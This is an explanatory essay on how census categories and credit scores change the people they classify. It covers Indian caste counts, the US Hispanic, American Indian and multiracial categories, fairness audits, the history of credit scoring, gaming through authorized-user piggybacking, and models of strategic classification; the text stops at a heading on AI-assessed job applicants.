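British officials recorded caste in every Indian census from 1872 to 1931. A caste is a hereditary group whose members traditionally marry one another, and India has thousands. Old religious texts divide Hindu society into four broad ranks: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (merchants and farmers) and Shudras (servants and labourers). Local people often disputed which rank a caste belonged to. Chandramouli, who ran India's 2011 census, writes in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026) that the colonial counts turned fluid identities into rigid official ones and encouraged castes to compete for status.

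The competition grew after 1901, when the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, told his officers to rank castes by social precedence. The Khatris, a trading caste of northern India, learned that they might be classed as Vaishyas. They held a protest conference at Bareilly, gathered evidence that they descended from Kshatriyas, and persuaded the census office to accept it. In Bengal, L. S. S. O'Malley, who ran the 1911 count there, received hundreds of petitions from castes that wanted a new name or a higher place. He reported that the petitions weighed a maund and a half, more than 50 kilograms. In 1931 the commissioner, J. H. Hutton, still complained of a "pestiferous deluge of representations" at every census, and blamed Risley for it.

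Some castes also gave up meat and alcohol, or put on the sacred thread of the higher ranks, to support their claims. Cattle-keeping castes from several provinces adopted the common name Yadav and founded an all-India association in the 1920s.

It is hard to say how much of this the census caused. Castes had competed for rank long before the census, and the army, the courts and the schools used caste too. The historian Nicholas Dirks argues that British rule made caste the main way of describing Indian society, while Sumit Guha points out that Indian rulers were already counting households by caste before the British arrived. The petitions are better evidence of the census's effect than the changes in custom, because petitioners asked the census office for a different entry in its tables.

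### Caste in India's new census

After independence, the government stopped counting most castes. From 1951 it recorded only whether people belonged to the Scheduled Castes (SC), formerly called untouchables, or the Scheduled Tribes (ST). Chandramouli describes this as an attempt to foster common citizenship. But governments still wanted to help other disadvantaged castes, and the official commissions that identified these "Other Backward Classes" (OBC) had to rely on the 1931 count. Since the 1990s the central government has reserved 27 percent of its jobs for them. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, notes that OBC is an administrative category, not a caste. Even so, it now has its own organisations. One of them, the National OBC Federation, is threatening a mass protest in Delhi because the new census form has no separate OBC entry, according to Azmi in *OBC Community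 Objects To Absence Of Separate Category In Caste Census Gazette*.

That census is under way. *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the government published the 40 census questions in August 2026 and that the tenth reads "SC/ST/Caste". Enumerators have finished in most of the snow-bound Himalayan areas. According to *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026), door-to-door counting starts on December 1 in four states with elections due and runs from January 25 to February 28, 2027, in most of the country. The government has postponed the count in Manipur, where there has been violence, and has not set a new date.

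The current dispute is over how to record the answers. Members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes choose from a list of options, while everyone else names their caste in their own words. Two leaders of the opposition Congress party, Mallikarjun Kharge and Rahul Gandhi, asked the prime minister for a drop-down list instead. They warned in a letter, quoted in Prokerala's *Kharge, Rahul Gandhi write to PM Modi* (2026), that one caste could end up as thousands of separate entries. Pudhari News' *Census 2027 Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court has since rejected a demand for such a list of OBC castes.

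A separate government survey ran into this problem in 2011, when it let people name their own caste. Chandramouli says it produced several hundred thousand different entries, including surnames, clans, occupations and misspellings. Officials never released the caste results.

A list would avoid this problem, but it would also influence the answers. Somebody whose caste has a local name would have to choose the nearest listed one, and might keep using that name afterwards. With free answers, officials have to decide after the count which names belong together, and a caste's official size depends on those decisions. Caste associations therefore have a reason to lobby before the count if there is a list, and after it if there isn't.

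### How "Hispanic" became a category

In the United States, officials and activists built a category together. The Census Bureau counted "Mexican" as a race only once, in 1930, and dropped it partly because Mexican American organisations objected. For the next four decades, according to *Counting the State*, the bureau tried other indicators, such as a Spanish surname or Spanish as a mother tongue. It classified most Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans as white.

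The sociologist Cristina Mora explains in an interview quoted in Legally Sociable's *The historical emergence of the category Hispanic in the United States* (2014) that activists who wanted federal help could not show how much poorer Mexican Americans were than other whites, because the census tables counted them all together as white. The activists asked the Census Bureau for a separate category. Late in its preparations for the 1970 census, the bureau added a question on Spanish origin to a long form that only a sample of households received. The resulting figure was 9.1 million people, at least 98 percent of whom were also recorded as white, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. Activists considered that figure a serious undercount.

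Congress ordered better data in the late 1970s, and the 1980 form asked every household about Spanish or Hispanic origin. According to SAGE Sociology's (2014) summary of Mora's 2014 article, officials and ethnic organisations first negotiated what the category would cover, then worked together to popularise it. Spanish-language television played a large part in popularising it. Mora told WNYC Studios that the network now called Univision made commercials and documentaries urging viewers to mark themselves as Hispanic. In one, the American football player Efrén Herrera introduced his family in English and Spanish.

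The 1980 census counted 14.6 million Hispanics. Lobby groups now had a national number to use in arguments about schools, poverty and voting, and broadcasters could show advertisers how large their audience was. Births and immigration account for some of the increase of 5.5 million since 1970. The rest came from asking more people a better question after a publicity campaign, so the increase does not measure how fast the group grew.

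Mora's *Making Hispanics* traces how the people who built the category came to treat it as something that had always existed. The category was less successful as an identity. In a 2011 survey by the Pew Hispanic Center, 24 percent of Hispanic adults said they most often called themselves "Hispanic" or "Latino", while 51 percent used their family's country of origin. Organisations, broadcasters and government agencies can therefore all use a category even when most of its members prefer another name.

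Critics use the same history to argue that the influence of organised groups is improper. The Heritage Foundation's *The Census Advisory Committee on Race and Ethnicity Must Be Terminated* quotes Mora's book to argue against the committee through which such groups advised the bureau. The Commerce Department disbanded the committee in 2025. The history shows that lobbying shaped the category, but it doesn't follow that the category is useless, since the poverty that activists wanted to measure existed before anyone could tabulate it.

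### The American Indian count

The number of American Indians and Alaska Natives in the census rose 72 percent between 1970 and 1980, from about 827,000 to 1.42 million, or about 5.6 percent a year. An excess of births over deaths rarely adds more than 4 percent a year to a population, and few American Indians are immigrants. Some of the people counted in 1980 must therefore have been recorded as another race in 1970, unless the earlier census missed them.

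Part of the explanation is that people had begun to fill in the forms themselves. Enumerators used to decide a person's race by looking, and they recorded many American Indians as white. The sociologist Joane Nagel also credits the Indian rights movement of the late 1960s and 1970s, which made many people of mixed descent more willing to claim an Indian identity. Personal gain is a weaker explanation, because ticking the box brings no personal benefit. Tribes decide who is a member, and many require a minimum share of Indian ancestry.

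Census totals can't show who changed their answer. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) compares the same people's answers in the 2000 and 2010 censuses, using records the Census Bureau had linked by name, date of birth and other details. The researchers started with 199.9 million linked people and removed those whose answers might be unreliable, for instance because a neighbour had supplied them or the bureau had filled in a missing race. Of the remaining 161.7 million, 9.8 million (6.1 percent) were reported as a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010 than in 2000.

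The table shows four of the groups, all non-Hispanic, in thousands of people. Because of rounding, some rows are out by one.

| Answer | In 2000 | Left | Stayed | Joined | In 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 124,766 | 2,001 | 122,765 | 1,392 | 124,157 |
| Black only | 15,455 | 573 | 14,882 | 403 | 15,285 |
| American Indian only | 1,046 | 322 | 723 | 319 | 1,043 |
| White and American Indian | 576 | 441 | 135 | 516 | 650 |

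Of the people counted as "American Indian only" in 2000, 31 percent had left the category by the second count, but almost as many people had joined it. The total therefore fell by only about 2,900 people, or 0.3 percent, and comparing the two totals would not reveal the turnover. Under 2 percent of white respondents and under 4 percent of black respondents left their categories.

Changed answers must have added a great many people to the count of American Indians in the 1970s, but among the linked people they added none to the single-race group between 2000 and 2010. They did add about 75,000 to the group who reported being both white and American Indian, an increase of 13 percent.

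Some of the changes come from errors. Liebler and colleagues expect that between 0.2 and 1.2 percent of the links join two different people's records. If the higher figure applied to American Indians, it would explain about 12,500 of the 322,000 departures. A different member of the household may also have filled in the second form. Some of the most common changes followed a new instruction on the 2010 form that Hispanic origins are not races. 2.4 million Hispanics moved from "Some Other Race" to white, while 1.2 million moved the other way.

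The linked people were also not typical of the country, because groups who often change their answers were less likely to be linked. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 8.3 percent of everyone counted in 2000 would have changed their answer to one or both questions by 2010. Their figures for race alone come to 7.3 percent.

The Census Bureau also interviews some households again soon after each census. In these interviews, 8 percent of people gave a different race in 2000, and 6 percent did in 2010. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to change their answers about as much over a few months as over ten years, so the changes between censuses may not mean that identities shifted over the decade. Many of these people probably have more than one answer that they consider true, and choose between them each time somebody asks. The study can't confirm this,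 because it had only two forms per person and no information about anyone's reasons.

People's census answers about their identity also change outside the United States. In Australia, about 10 percent of people recorded as Indigenous in 2006 had given a non-Indigenous answer or no answer by 2011, according to a study cited in *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*.

### The multiracial increase of 2020

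A count can also jump when respondents answer as they did before. Until 2000, the American census form allowed only one race per person. A few thousand campaigners, many of them white women married to black men, wanted to report more than one race for their children, and in 1997 the government agreed to let people "mark one or more". Civil rights organisations had feared that this would shrink the groups they represented, so officials decided to count anyone who marked white and one minority race as a member of that minority for legal purposes. This made little difference at first, because only about 2 percent of people marked more than one race in 2000.

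The US census classified 2.9 percent of the population as multiracial in 2010 and 10.2 percent in 2020. In *The Multiracial Complication*, Starr and Pao (2024) argue that most of this increase, which newspapers called a "multiracial boom", was an illusion created by new methods. The Census Bureau's own large annual survey had put the share at 3.4 percent in 2019.

The 2020 form asked people who marked white or black to write in their origins. A computer program then compared up to six origins with the race they had marked. If someone marked only white and wrote "Argentina", the program recorded them as white and "some other race", because it did not classify Latin American origins as white. A white immigrant who wrote "South African" was recorded as white and black, and could then count as black for some legal purposes. This program is a classifier, like the school district's model and cutoff,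 but it overrode a category that people had chosen for themselves.

The bureau has not published what the 2020 totals would have been under the old rules, so Starr and Pao looked for indirect evidence in its annual surveys from 2019 and 2021, before and after the surveys adopted the new methods. Among Hispanics, the number recorded as white alone fell by about two-thirds, and the number recorded as white and some other race rose roughly eightfold. It is very unlikely that so many people changed how they saw themselves in two years.

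Starr and Pao also point out that the multiracial count rose by almost 700 percent among people aged 65 and over, more than in any younger group. If the increase came from more people being born to parents of different races, or adopting a multiracial identity, the young should account for most of it. This is weaker evidence than the surveys, because few older people were in the category in 2010, so even a small rise in their number would be a large percentage increase.

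Starr and Pao's method cannot separate the effect of the program from the effect of the new question. Some people may have marked a second box because the new question led them to think about their ancestors. Starr and Pao also accept that the multiracial population is really growing, though much more slowly than the headlines suggested.

In Tsou's terms, this is mostly a revision without the change in people that a looping effect requires, as when a school district raises its cutoff to save money. Lobbying by ethnic organisations for more detailed data played a part, but Starr and Pao say the bureau decided on the recoding by itself. A loop could still start if people who read that one American in ten is multiracial find it more natural to describe themselves that way in 2030, though nobody has yet tested this.

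### Dividing a change into its causes

All of these cases fit one piece of bookkeeping. Between two censuses, a group's count changes as follows:

change in count = births − deaths + net migration + people changing their answer + the agency changing its coding

Each of the last two terms is a net figure, the number of people who join the group in that way minus the number who leave. The equation assumes that both censuses missed about the same share of the group. If the second census counted a larger share, the equation needs another term for the difference.

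Take an invented group that grows from 2.0 million to 2.6 million in ten years.

| Cause | Change in millions |
|---|---|
| Births | +0.25 |
| Deaths | −0.15 |
| Net migration | +0.05 |
| People changing their answer | +0.20 |
| The agency changing its coding | +0.25 |
| Total | +0.60 |

A newspaper would report growth of 30 percent. Births, deaths and migration together account for only 0.15 million people, or 7.5 percentage points of that growth. A demographer with good records of all three could work out that the other 0.45 million had other causes, but could not break that figure down by cause.

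To measure how much of the growth came from the new coding rules, the agency has to run the old and new rules on the same forms. The difference is the 0.25 million. Linked records can then show how many people changed their answers, provided the researchers apply one set of rules to both years, as Liebler and colleagues did with written-in answers. Even then, the 0.20 million who changed may include people who answered differently only because the question had changed. The effect Hacking had in mind can appear only in this 0.20 million, which is a third of the growth in the example.

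### What this means for AI systems and fairness audits

A fairness audit compares how a model treats different groups, such as the rates at which a lender's model approves black and white applicants. US law bars most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants their race, so auditors often estimate it. A common method starts with census tables showing how people with a given surname divide among the racial categories, then adjusts for the applicant's neighbourhood. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* cautions that the census categories behind such methods reflect the priorities of the people who created them. The categories also reflect the coding rules of a particular year.

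Suppose everyone in the invented group applies for a loan. The model approves 40 percent of the 2.15 million people who would have been in the group under the old rules and with their old answers. It approves 60 percent of both the 0.45 million newcomers and the majority. The group's approval rate is now 43.5 percent, and its gap with the majority has narrowed from 20 percentage points to 16.5. An auditor might conclude that the lender had made progress, even though the model's decisions have not changed.

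Changed answers pose a greater danger for some groups than for others. More than 95 percent of the white, black and Asian respondents in the linked data reported the same race in 2000 and 2010, partly because institutions help keep these categories stable. Changed answers are therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between black and white applicants. But if a lender had kept using the race American Indians reported in 2000, its records would not have matched the 2010 answers of nearly a third of the group.

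American auditors will soon have to deal with another revision. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standards for federal statistics, combined the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin into one and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. When the Census Bureau tested a combined question in 2015, about 70 percent of Hispanics chose only "Hispanic". The share who identified as white alone was 19 percent, compared with about half with two questions.

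Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the new standard. In 2025 the office extended the deadline by six months, and that December its chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said that the administration was reviewing the standard. The Census Bureau does not have to send Congress the wording of its 2030 questions until April 2028. An auditor may therefore have to combine data from both kinds of form for some years. Storing each person's original answer with the question and the coding rules would help, because the auditor could then calculate every gap under both sets of rules before deciding that a model has become fairer.

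## How borrowers respond to credit scores

People have a stronger reason to respond to a credit score than to a census category, because a higher score can make a mortgage thousands of dollars cheaper. A borrower can raise the score by becoming more reliable or by changing only what the record shows. Lenders adapt too, because scores affect which loans they can sell and at what price.

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. The best-known American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. Its formula uses a person's credit report, the record of loans, card balances and late payments that companies called credit bureaus keep on most adults.

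### From reputation to a number

American credit reporting relied on gossip from the start. In 1841 the merchant Lewis Tappan opened the Mercantile Agency in New York, and its correspondents around the country reported on shopkeepers' honesty and drinking as well as their property. Josh Lauer's history *Creditworthy* (2017) describes how this practice spread from merchants to ordinary customers. As late as the 1960s, investigators for the Retail Credit Company, which later became the credit bureau Equifax, asked neighbours about people's home lives. In 1970 Congress gave people the right to find out what their files contained and to dispute it.

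Statisticians were looking for facts that predicted repayment better than reputation did. In 1941 the economist David Durand compared about 7,200 good and bad instalment loans. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company now called FICO, which sold lenders scorecards, tables that gave an applicant points for things like years in the same job. A clerk added up the points. The company built each scorecard from a single lender's past customers, so an applicant could score well with one lender and badly with another.

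The general-purpose FICO score of 1989 used only credit bureau data, so any lender could buy the same number for almost any adult. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders, brought the score into the mortgage market by telling lenders to use it. Freddie Mac advised them to treat a score below 620 as a strong sign of unacceptable credit. The sociologist Martha Poon argued in 2009 that these cutoffs, besides sorting existing borrowers, made it possible to build a large market in "subprime" loans, because investors could now recognise such a loan by the borrower's score.

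For most of this time borrowers could not see their scores. Fair, Isaac, as the company was then called, argued that people would misunderstand them. In 2000 the online lender E-Loan began showing customers their scores anyway, and soon lost access to them. California then passed a law requiring mortgage lenders to disclose scores, and in 2001 Fair, Isaac started selling them to the public. Since 2011 federal law has required a lender that turns someone down because of a score to tell that person the score.

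### The 620 cutoff in late 2026

The 620 cutoff lasted thirty years in the mainstream mortgage market. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed it for new applications that lenders submit to Desktop Underwriter, the company's automated approval system, from November 16, 2025. The system now relies on its own analysis of the applicant's risk factors. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*.

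Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) still sets a minimum score of 620 for fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate ones when a person assesses the application instead of the automated system. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists a change that will align the two minimums from February 22, 2027. Fannie Mae also adjusts the price of a loan according to the borrower's score, however the lender assessed the application. Borrowers near 620 therefore still gain from extra points, though often through a lower price rather than approval.

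Borrowers also have more than one score to aim for. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) opened the market on September 9 to VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO created by the three national credit bureaus. That month, 37 percent of conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore, according to Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. The regulator has also approved a newer FICO model, 10T, but lenders can't yet use it for loans they sell to Fannie Mae. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that pilot lenders should deliver the first loans scored with 10T in December 2027.

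### Showing borrowers their scores

Ideally, people who see their credit score would start paying their bills on time. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman tested whether this happens in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), a field experiment with more than 400,000 customers of the student lender Sallie Mae. They randomly assigned most borrowers to receive a quarterly email announcing that an updated FICO score was available on the lender's website, while the control group did not get the emails.

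Over the first year, the emails reduced the share of borrowers with a payment at least 30 days late by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 4 percent of the control group's rate. The average FICO score rose by about two-thirds of a point. In a follow-up survey, people who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, which may explain the change, since people who believe their credit is excellent have little reason to worry about one late payment.

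An improvement of two-thirds of a point on a 550-point scale is tiny, but it is averaged over everyone who was sent an email, including the many who never looked at their score. The effect on those who did look was presumably larger. The emails may also have worked partly by reminding people that bills were due. Still, paying on time is what lenders want the score to measure, so this is good evidence that a visible score can lead to real improvement. It is classificatory feedback without a loop, because the improvement was far too small to force anyone to revise the score.

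### Changing the record

A borrower can also raise a score without becoming a safer customer. Suppose Dana, the pupil from the invented school district, is now nineteen and has a credit card with a $1,000 limit. Dana charges $800 a month and always pays in full. The bank sends the bureau the balance from each monthly statement, so the report shows Dana using 80 percent of the limit, which lowers the score. If Dana pays $700 a few days before the statement instead of a few days after, the report shows 10 percent and the score rises, even though Dana's spending and income haven't changed.

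This trick is less useful with VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, which use the trend in balances over time as well as the latest balance. But Dana could gain more from somebody else's record by becoming an authorized user, a person who may use another person's card without being liable for the debt. If Dana's mother has held a card for twenty years and adds Dana to it, Dana's report immediately gains twenty years of payments.

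In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) trace this opportunity to a rule against sex discrimination. Married women had complained that they could not get credit because bureaus had listed the couple's accounts under the husband's name. Since 1975, a federal regulation has required lenders to report a card's history for a spouse who is an authorized user, and to consider that history when she applies for credit. Most lenders reported all authorized users without marking which ones were spouses. Credit scoring companies couldn't tell them apart, so they counted the card's history for every authorized user.

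In 2007 companies began charging customers a fee to be added as authorized users on strangers' credit cards, a practice known as piggybacking. The cardholder received part of the fee, and the customer never got the card or its number. To estimate how much this could change scores, Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve took 232,467 credit records from June 2003 and added an imaginary card to each. The card was opened in March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with their own model, which was built to resemble the commercial ones and ranked people from 0 to 100.

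Scores rose by 6.9 points on average. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9. The card lifted more than a quarter of subprime borrowers into the next band, but only 7.9 percent of those with two or more recent late payments. Piggybacking therefore helps people with little information on their records much more than people with negative information. These gains are close to the most one card could produce, because the researchers chose an unusually good one.

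Authorized-user accounts once had some value as evidence. When the researchers rebuilt their model without them, its accuracy fell from 57.1 to 57.0 on a common measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad, where 100 is perfect. The accounts helped more for people with short records. But these data predate the trade in strangers' cards. An authorized user in 2003 was often a relative who shared the cardholder's money and habits, whereas someone who rents a place on a card shares only its record.

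Fair, Isaac first announced that its next model, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. That would have hurt the spouses the regulation protects, and in 2008 the company decided to keep the accounts but make them harder to exploit. Avery and colleagues write that the revised model gave these accounts less weight, while the VantageScore of that time excluded them. This was nearly a full looping effect, since borrowers altered their records in the same direction and Fair, Isaac revised its model in response. It was incomplete because hardly anyone had become a different kind of borrower.

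The revision did not reach the whole market, because the "classic" FICO versions that Fannie Mae still accepts are older than FICO 08. Instead, Fannie Mae's *B3-5.3-06, Authorized Users of Credit* (2009) instructs people who assess applications by hand to disregard most of these accounts. An account counts if it belongs to the applicant's spouse or another borrower on the mortgage, or if the applicant can show, for instance with cancelled cheques, that they alone have made the payments for the past year. These conditions are much harder to meet for someone who has paid to join a stranger's account. They do not apply to Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated system, and *Fannie Mae Issues Selling Guide Announcement SEL-2026-06* (2026) reports that lenders need not investigate further when the system approves a loan, unless it instructs them to.

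### Lenders who lend to the score

A score can also stop working because lenders change, even if borrowers and their records stay the same. A lender who meets an applicant may learn soft information, which is information that no credit report contains, such as that the applicant's employer is about to close. Lenders have good reason to collect soft information when they will hold a loan for thirty years, but much less when they will sell the loan next month to investors who look only at the FICO score and the size of the deposit.

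In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with a credit score of 640, 80 have secure jobs and 20 have insecure ones. Five percent of those with secure jobs would default, as would half of the others. A careful lender turns down the 20 with insecure jobs, so 4 of its 80 borrowers default. An analyst who studies these loans concludes that a score of 640 means a 5 percent risk of default. Then the lender starts selling its loans and stops asking about jobs. It lends to all 100 applicants and 14 default, so the default rate nearly triples even though the applicants and their scores are the same.

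In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found this pattern in American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors. In 1997, the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost half, as lenders based rates more on the information that investors could see.

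They then fitted a default model to loans from the early years, when lenders sold fewer of them, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few. House prices fell after 2006, which would have pushed defaults above almost any forecast. But the model underestimated most for borrowers about whom soft information would have mattered most, such as those who had supplied few documents about their income. A general fall in prices doesn't easily explain that. In the terms used for the school district, P(y | x) had changed, and lenders' reliance on the score had helped to change it. (A high interest rate can also cause a default directly, which is a separate problem.)

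Lenders can now work around a credit score by choosing between two scoring models. Fannie Mae lets the lender pick classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, as long as it uses the same model for every borrower on that loan. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, told an interviewer the company had seen perhaps thousands of people with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Once reports that Smith said the difference could save them thousands of dollars. Smith's company benefits when loans get cheaper. Other borrowers do worse on the new score, and Ali Ault, a loan originator, said this often happens to people with long credit records.

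Two models may assign different numbers to the same risk, so a gap of 66 points doesn't show that either score is wrong. But choosing the higher score is a problem even if both are accurate on average. If each score equals the borrower's true position on a common scale plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 30 points, the higher score will be about 17 points too high on average. The real figure is probably smaller, because both models use the same reports and their errors are therefore correlated. Investors could correct for this bias if they knew how often lenders compared the two scores.

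### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call the contest between a classifier and the people who adapt to it strategic classification. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the problem its name and its standard form in 2016. The decision-maker moves first by announcing a rule f, where f(x) = 1 means approval and f(x) = 0 means refusal. A person with features x can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If approval is worth b, the person chooses the x′ that makes

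b · f(x′) − c(x, x′)

as large as possible. The decision-maker, who sees only x′, tries to choose a rule that will still be accurate after everybody has moved.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 620. Approval is worth 30 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 1. For now, assume that the extra points are purely cosmetic, and that applicants whose original scores were 620 or more are sound while the rest are not. Somebody at 600 pays 20 to reach 620 and comes out 10 ahead. Somebody at 590 pays 30 and breaks even, and we can assume that they bother. Somebody at 589 would have to pay 31, so they stay where they are. Everyone from 590 to 619 therefore moves to exactly 620, and the lender approves all of them. (The resulting pile of people just above the cutoff is one possible sign of gaming.)

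A lender who foresees this can raise the cutoff to 650. Everyone who starts at 620 or above, and nobody below, can profitably reach it, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted. But the sound borrowers from 620 to 649, who previously qualified without spending anything, now have to pay between 1 and 30 each to inflate their scores. If there are 100 people at each score, these 3,000 borrowers spend 46,500 in all, an average of 15.5 each. The 3,000 unsound applicants from 590 to 619 spent the same total under the old cutoff. The lender has recovered its accuracy by moving the cost of gaming from unsound borrowers to sound ones. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) call the cost to qualified people the social burden of a classifier.

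The burden is heavier for people who must pay more to raise their scores. If some applicants pay 2 per point, perhaps because they have no relative with an old credit card, they can afford to gain only 15 points. A sound borrower in this group who starts at 630 can't profitably reach 650 and doesn't get a loan. The higher cutoff is accurate only if everyone can game the score equally easily.

### Improvement or gaming

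All of this assumed that borrowers had gained points without becoming safer to lend to. If they instead gained the points by paying off debts, those who moved from 590 to 620 might now be as safe as anyone else at 620. Raising the cutoff to 650 would then shut out the people who had responded as the lender hoped, but the lender can't tell from the score alone which case it faces.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can each manipulate their record, really improve, or do nothing. Improvement costs more than manipulation but usually adds more points, though the number of points is partly luck. Ignoring luck, suppose that manipulation costs 5 and adds 20 points, improvement costs 15 and adds 60, and approval is still worth 30. Each person can choose only one option, and chooses the cheapest that will get them approved.

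| Original score | Cutoff at 620 | Cutoff at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 560 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 560–589 | Improve | Nothing |
| 590–599 | Improve | Improve |
| 600–619 | Manipulate | Improve |
| 620–629 | Nothing | Improve |
| 630–649 | Nothing | Manipulate |
| 650 and over | Nothing | Nothing |

Raising the cutoff has a good effect on people with scores from 600 to 619, who now have to make real improvements because a cosmetic change is no longer enough. It has a bad effect on people with scores from 560 to 589, who give up because even real improvement won't get them a loan. Some sound borrowers also start manipulating their scores. Whether the stricter cutoff is better overall depends on how many people have each score, how much money or effort cosmetic changes and real improvements take, and how many points each adds.

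Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that, under their assumptions, a firm that anticipates these responses will choose a stricter cutoff that discourages unqualified people from manipulating and encourages them to improve. They also find that fairness rules can backfire when a firm ignores people's responses. If a lender lowers the cutoff for a disadvantaged group from 650 to 620 to approve the same share of its members as of everyone else, people in the table with scores from 600 to 619 switch from improving to manipulating. The paper's numerical tests use real statistics on FICO scores but take people's responses from the model, so the tests don't show how often this happens.

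A lender's aims matter as well as its foresight. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) shows that a classifier chosen for accuracy can reward the wrong people. In the paper's model, each person first decides whether to behave well, which is harder for some people than for others. The classifier then receives a noisy signal of what they did. In one example, the best ordinary rule, which rewards people with high signals, leads 81 percent of people to behave well and classifies 78.7 percent correctly. A perverse rule that rewards only people with very low signals leads just 13 percent to behave well but classifies 80.1 percent correctly.

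The perverse rule is more accurate because it makes people more predictable. When hardly anybody behaves well, a classifier can assume that nobody does and usually be right. No lender would want this rule, since it would lose money on the defaults. But an auditor who compared the two rules on accuracy alone would prefer it, which is a reason to also check what a rule leads people to do.

These models have a single decision-maker and a single round. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) instead models many lenders and borrowers who adapt to one another over time by copying whatever has been working. Lenders tend to become strict, which burdens good borrowers. Outcomes improve if lenders get better at detecting false information or tell rejected applicants what they could change to qualify. When strict lenders give this advice, the model can also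 cycle: lenders relax, more borrowers fake information, lenders tighten again, and borrowers go back to improving. Lenders should not necessarily adapt as quickly as possible, because in some versions of the model faster retraining leads to a market in which unqualified borrowers get loans by faking information.

### An experiment with a phone-based score in Kenya

The theory depends on how hard it is for people to change their features, which lenders rarely know. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) set out to measure this in Kenya, where an estimated 27 percent of adults had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender at the time. These lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. Someone who learns that making many calls raises their score can make more calls.

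A team working with a research centre in Nairobi built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and paid them based on that use. They registered the study design in advance. In some weeks, the app offered payment for a particular behaviour, such as making more calls or sending more texts, and the team used people's responses to measure how hard that behaviour was to change. In other weeks, it paid people if a formula classified them in a certain way, for instance as having a high income, and some participants could see the formula.

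A little algebra shows how the costs enter. Suppose the formula pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and that moving from x to x′ costs (c/2)(x′ − x)². The person gains most by choosing

x′ = x + β/c.

A larger reward β produces more manipulation, and a higher cost c produces less. If everyone had the same c, they would all move by the same amount and the analyst could subtract it. But c differs between people, which can change their order. When β is 4, a person who sends 10 texts a week and has a c of 0.5 moves to 18, while a person who sends 12 and has a c of 4 moves to only 13.

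The researchers designed their formula from the start to give less weight to behaviours that people can easily manipulate, even if those behaviours predicted well in the original data, and more weight to those that are hard to change. In the experiment, this formula did better than standard machine learning once participants knew how it worked. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real people chose what to do with their own phones. But they were trying to earn small cash payments and never had to repay a loan. A borrower who badly needs money might go to more trouble to manipulate the score, and could also tell friends how to do it.

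### Borrowers who do not respond as expected

The standard model also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it in the best possible way. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with three habits from prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, they judge outcomes against what they expected, and they exaggerate small chances. An applicant just below a cutoff may therefore make a small effort to reach it, while someone further away may give up even though the effort would be worthwhile.

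A lender that expects perfect responses can make two opposite mistakes, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence and under-defence. The lender in the earlier example raised its cutoff to 650 because it expected everybody within 30 points to raise their scores to reach it. If half of the sound borrowers scoring 620 to 649 do nothing, the lender over-defends and refuses 1,500 good customers. If some people are instead so afraid of refusal that they are willing to raise their scores by up to 45 points, unsound applicants scoring 605 or more can reach 650. If all of them do, the lender under-defends and approves 1,500 people it meant to refuse.

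Lv and colleagues show that a classifier that allows for these habits can do better when people have them. This doesn't establish how strongly real borrowers have them, and general findings about gambles and investments may not carry over to credit. The Sallie Mae experiment suggests a simpler reason why people fail to respond, which is that many have the wrong idea of their score. If so, the right cutoff depends partly on how much borrowers know. A lender that sets the cutoff while few people look at their scores may have to move it after an email campaign gets more people to look, even if the formula stays the same.

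## How people behave when they know an AI is judging them

Job applicants who learn that an AI will assess their applications usually have to guess which answers will score well, whereas borrowers can look up what raises a credit score. If most applicants make the same guess, they will change their answers in the same direction, even if the guess is wrong.

### The AI assessment effect

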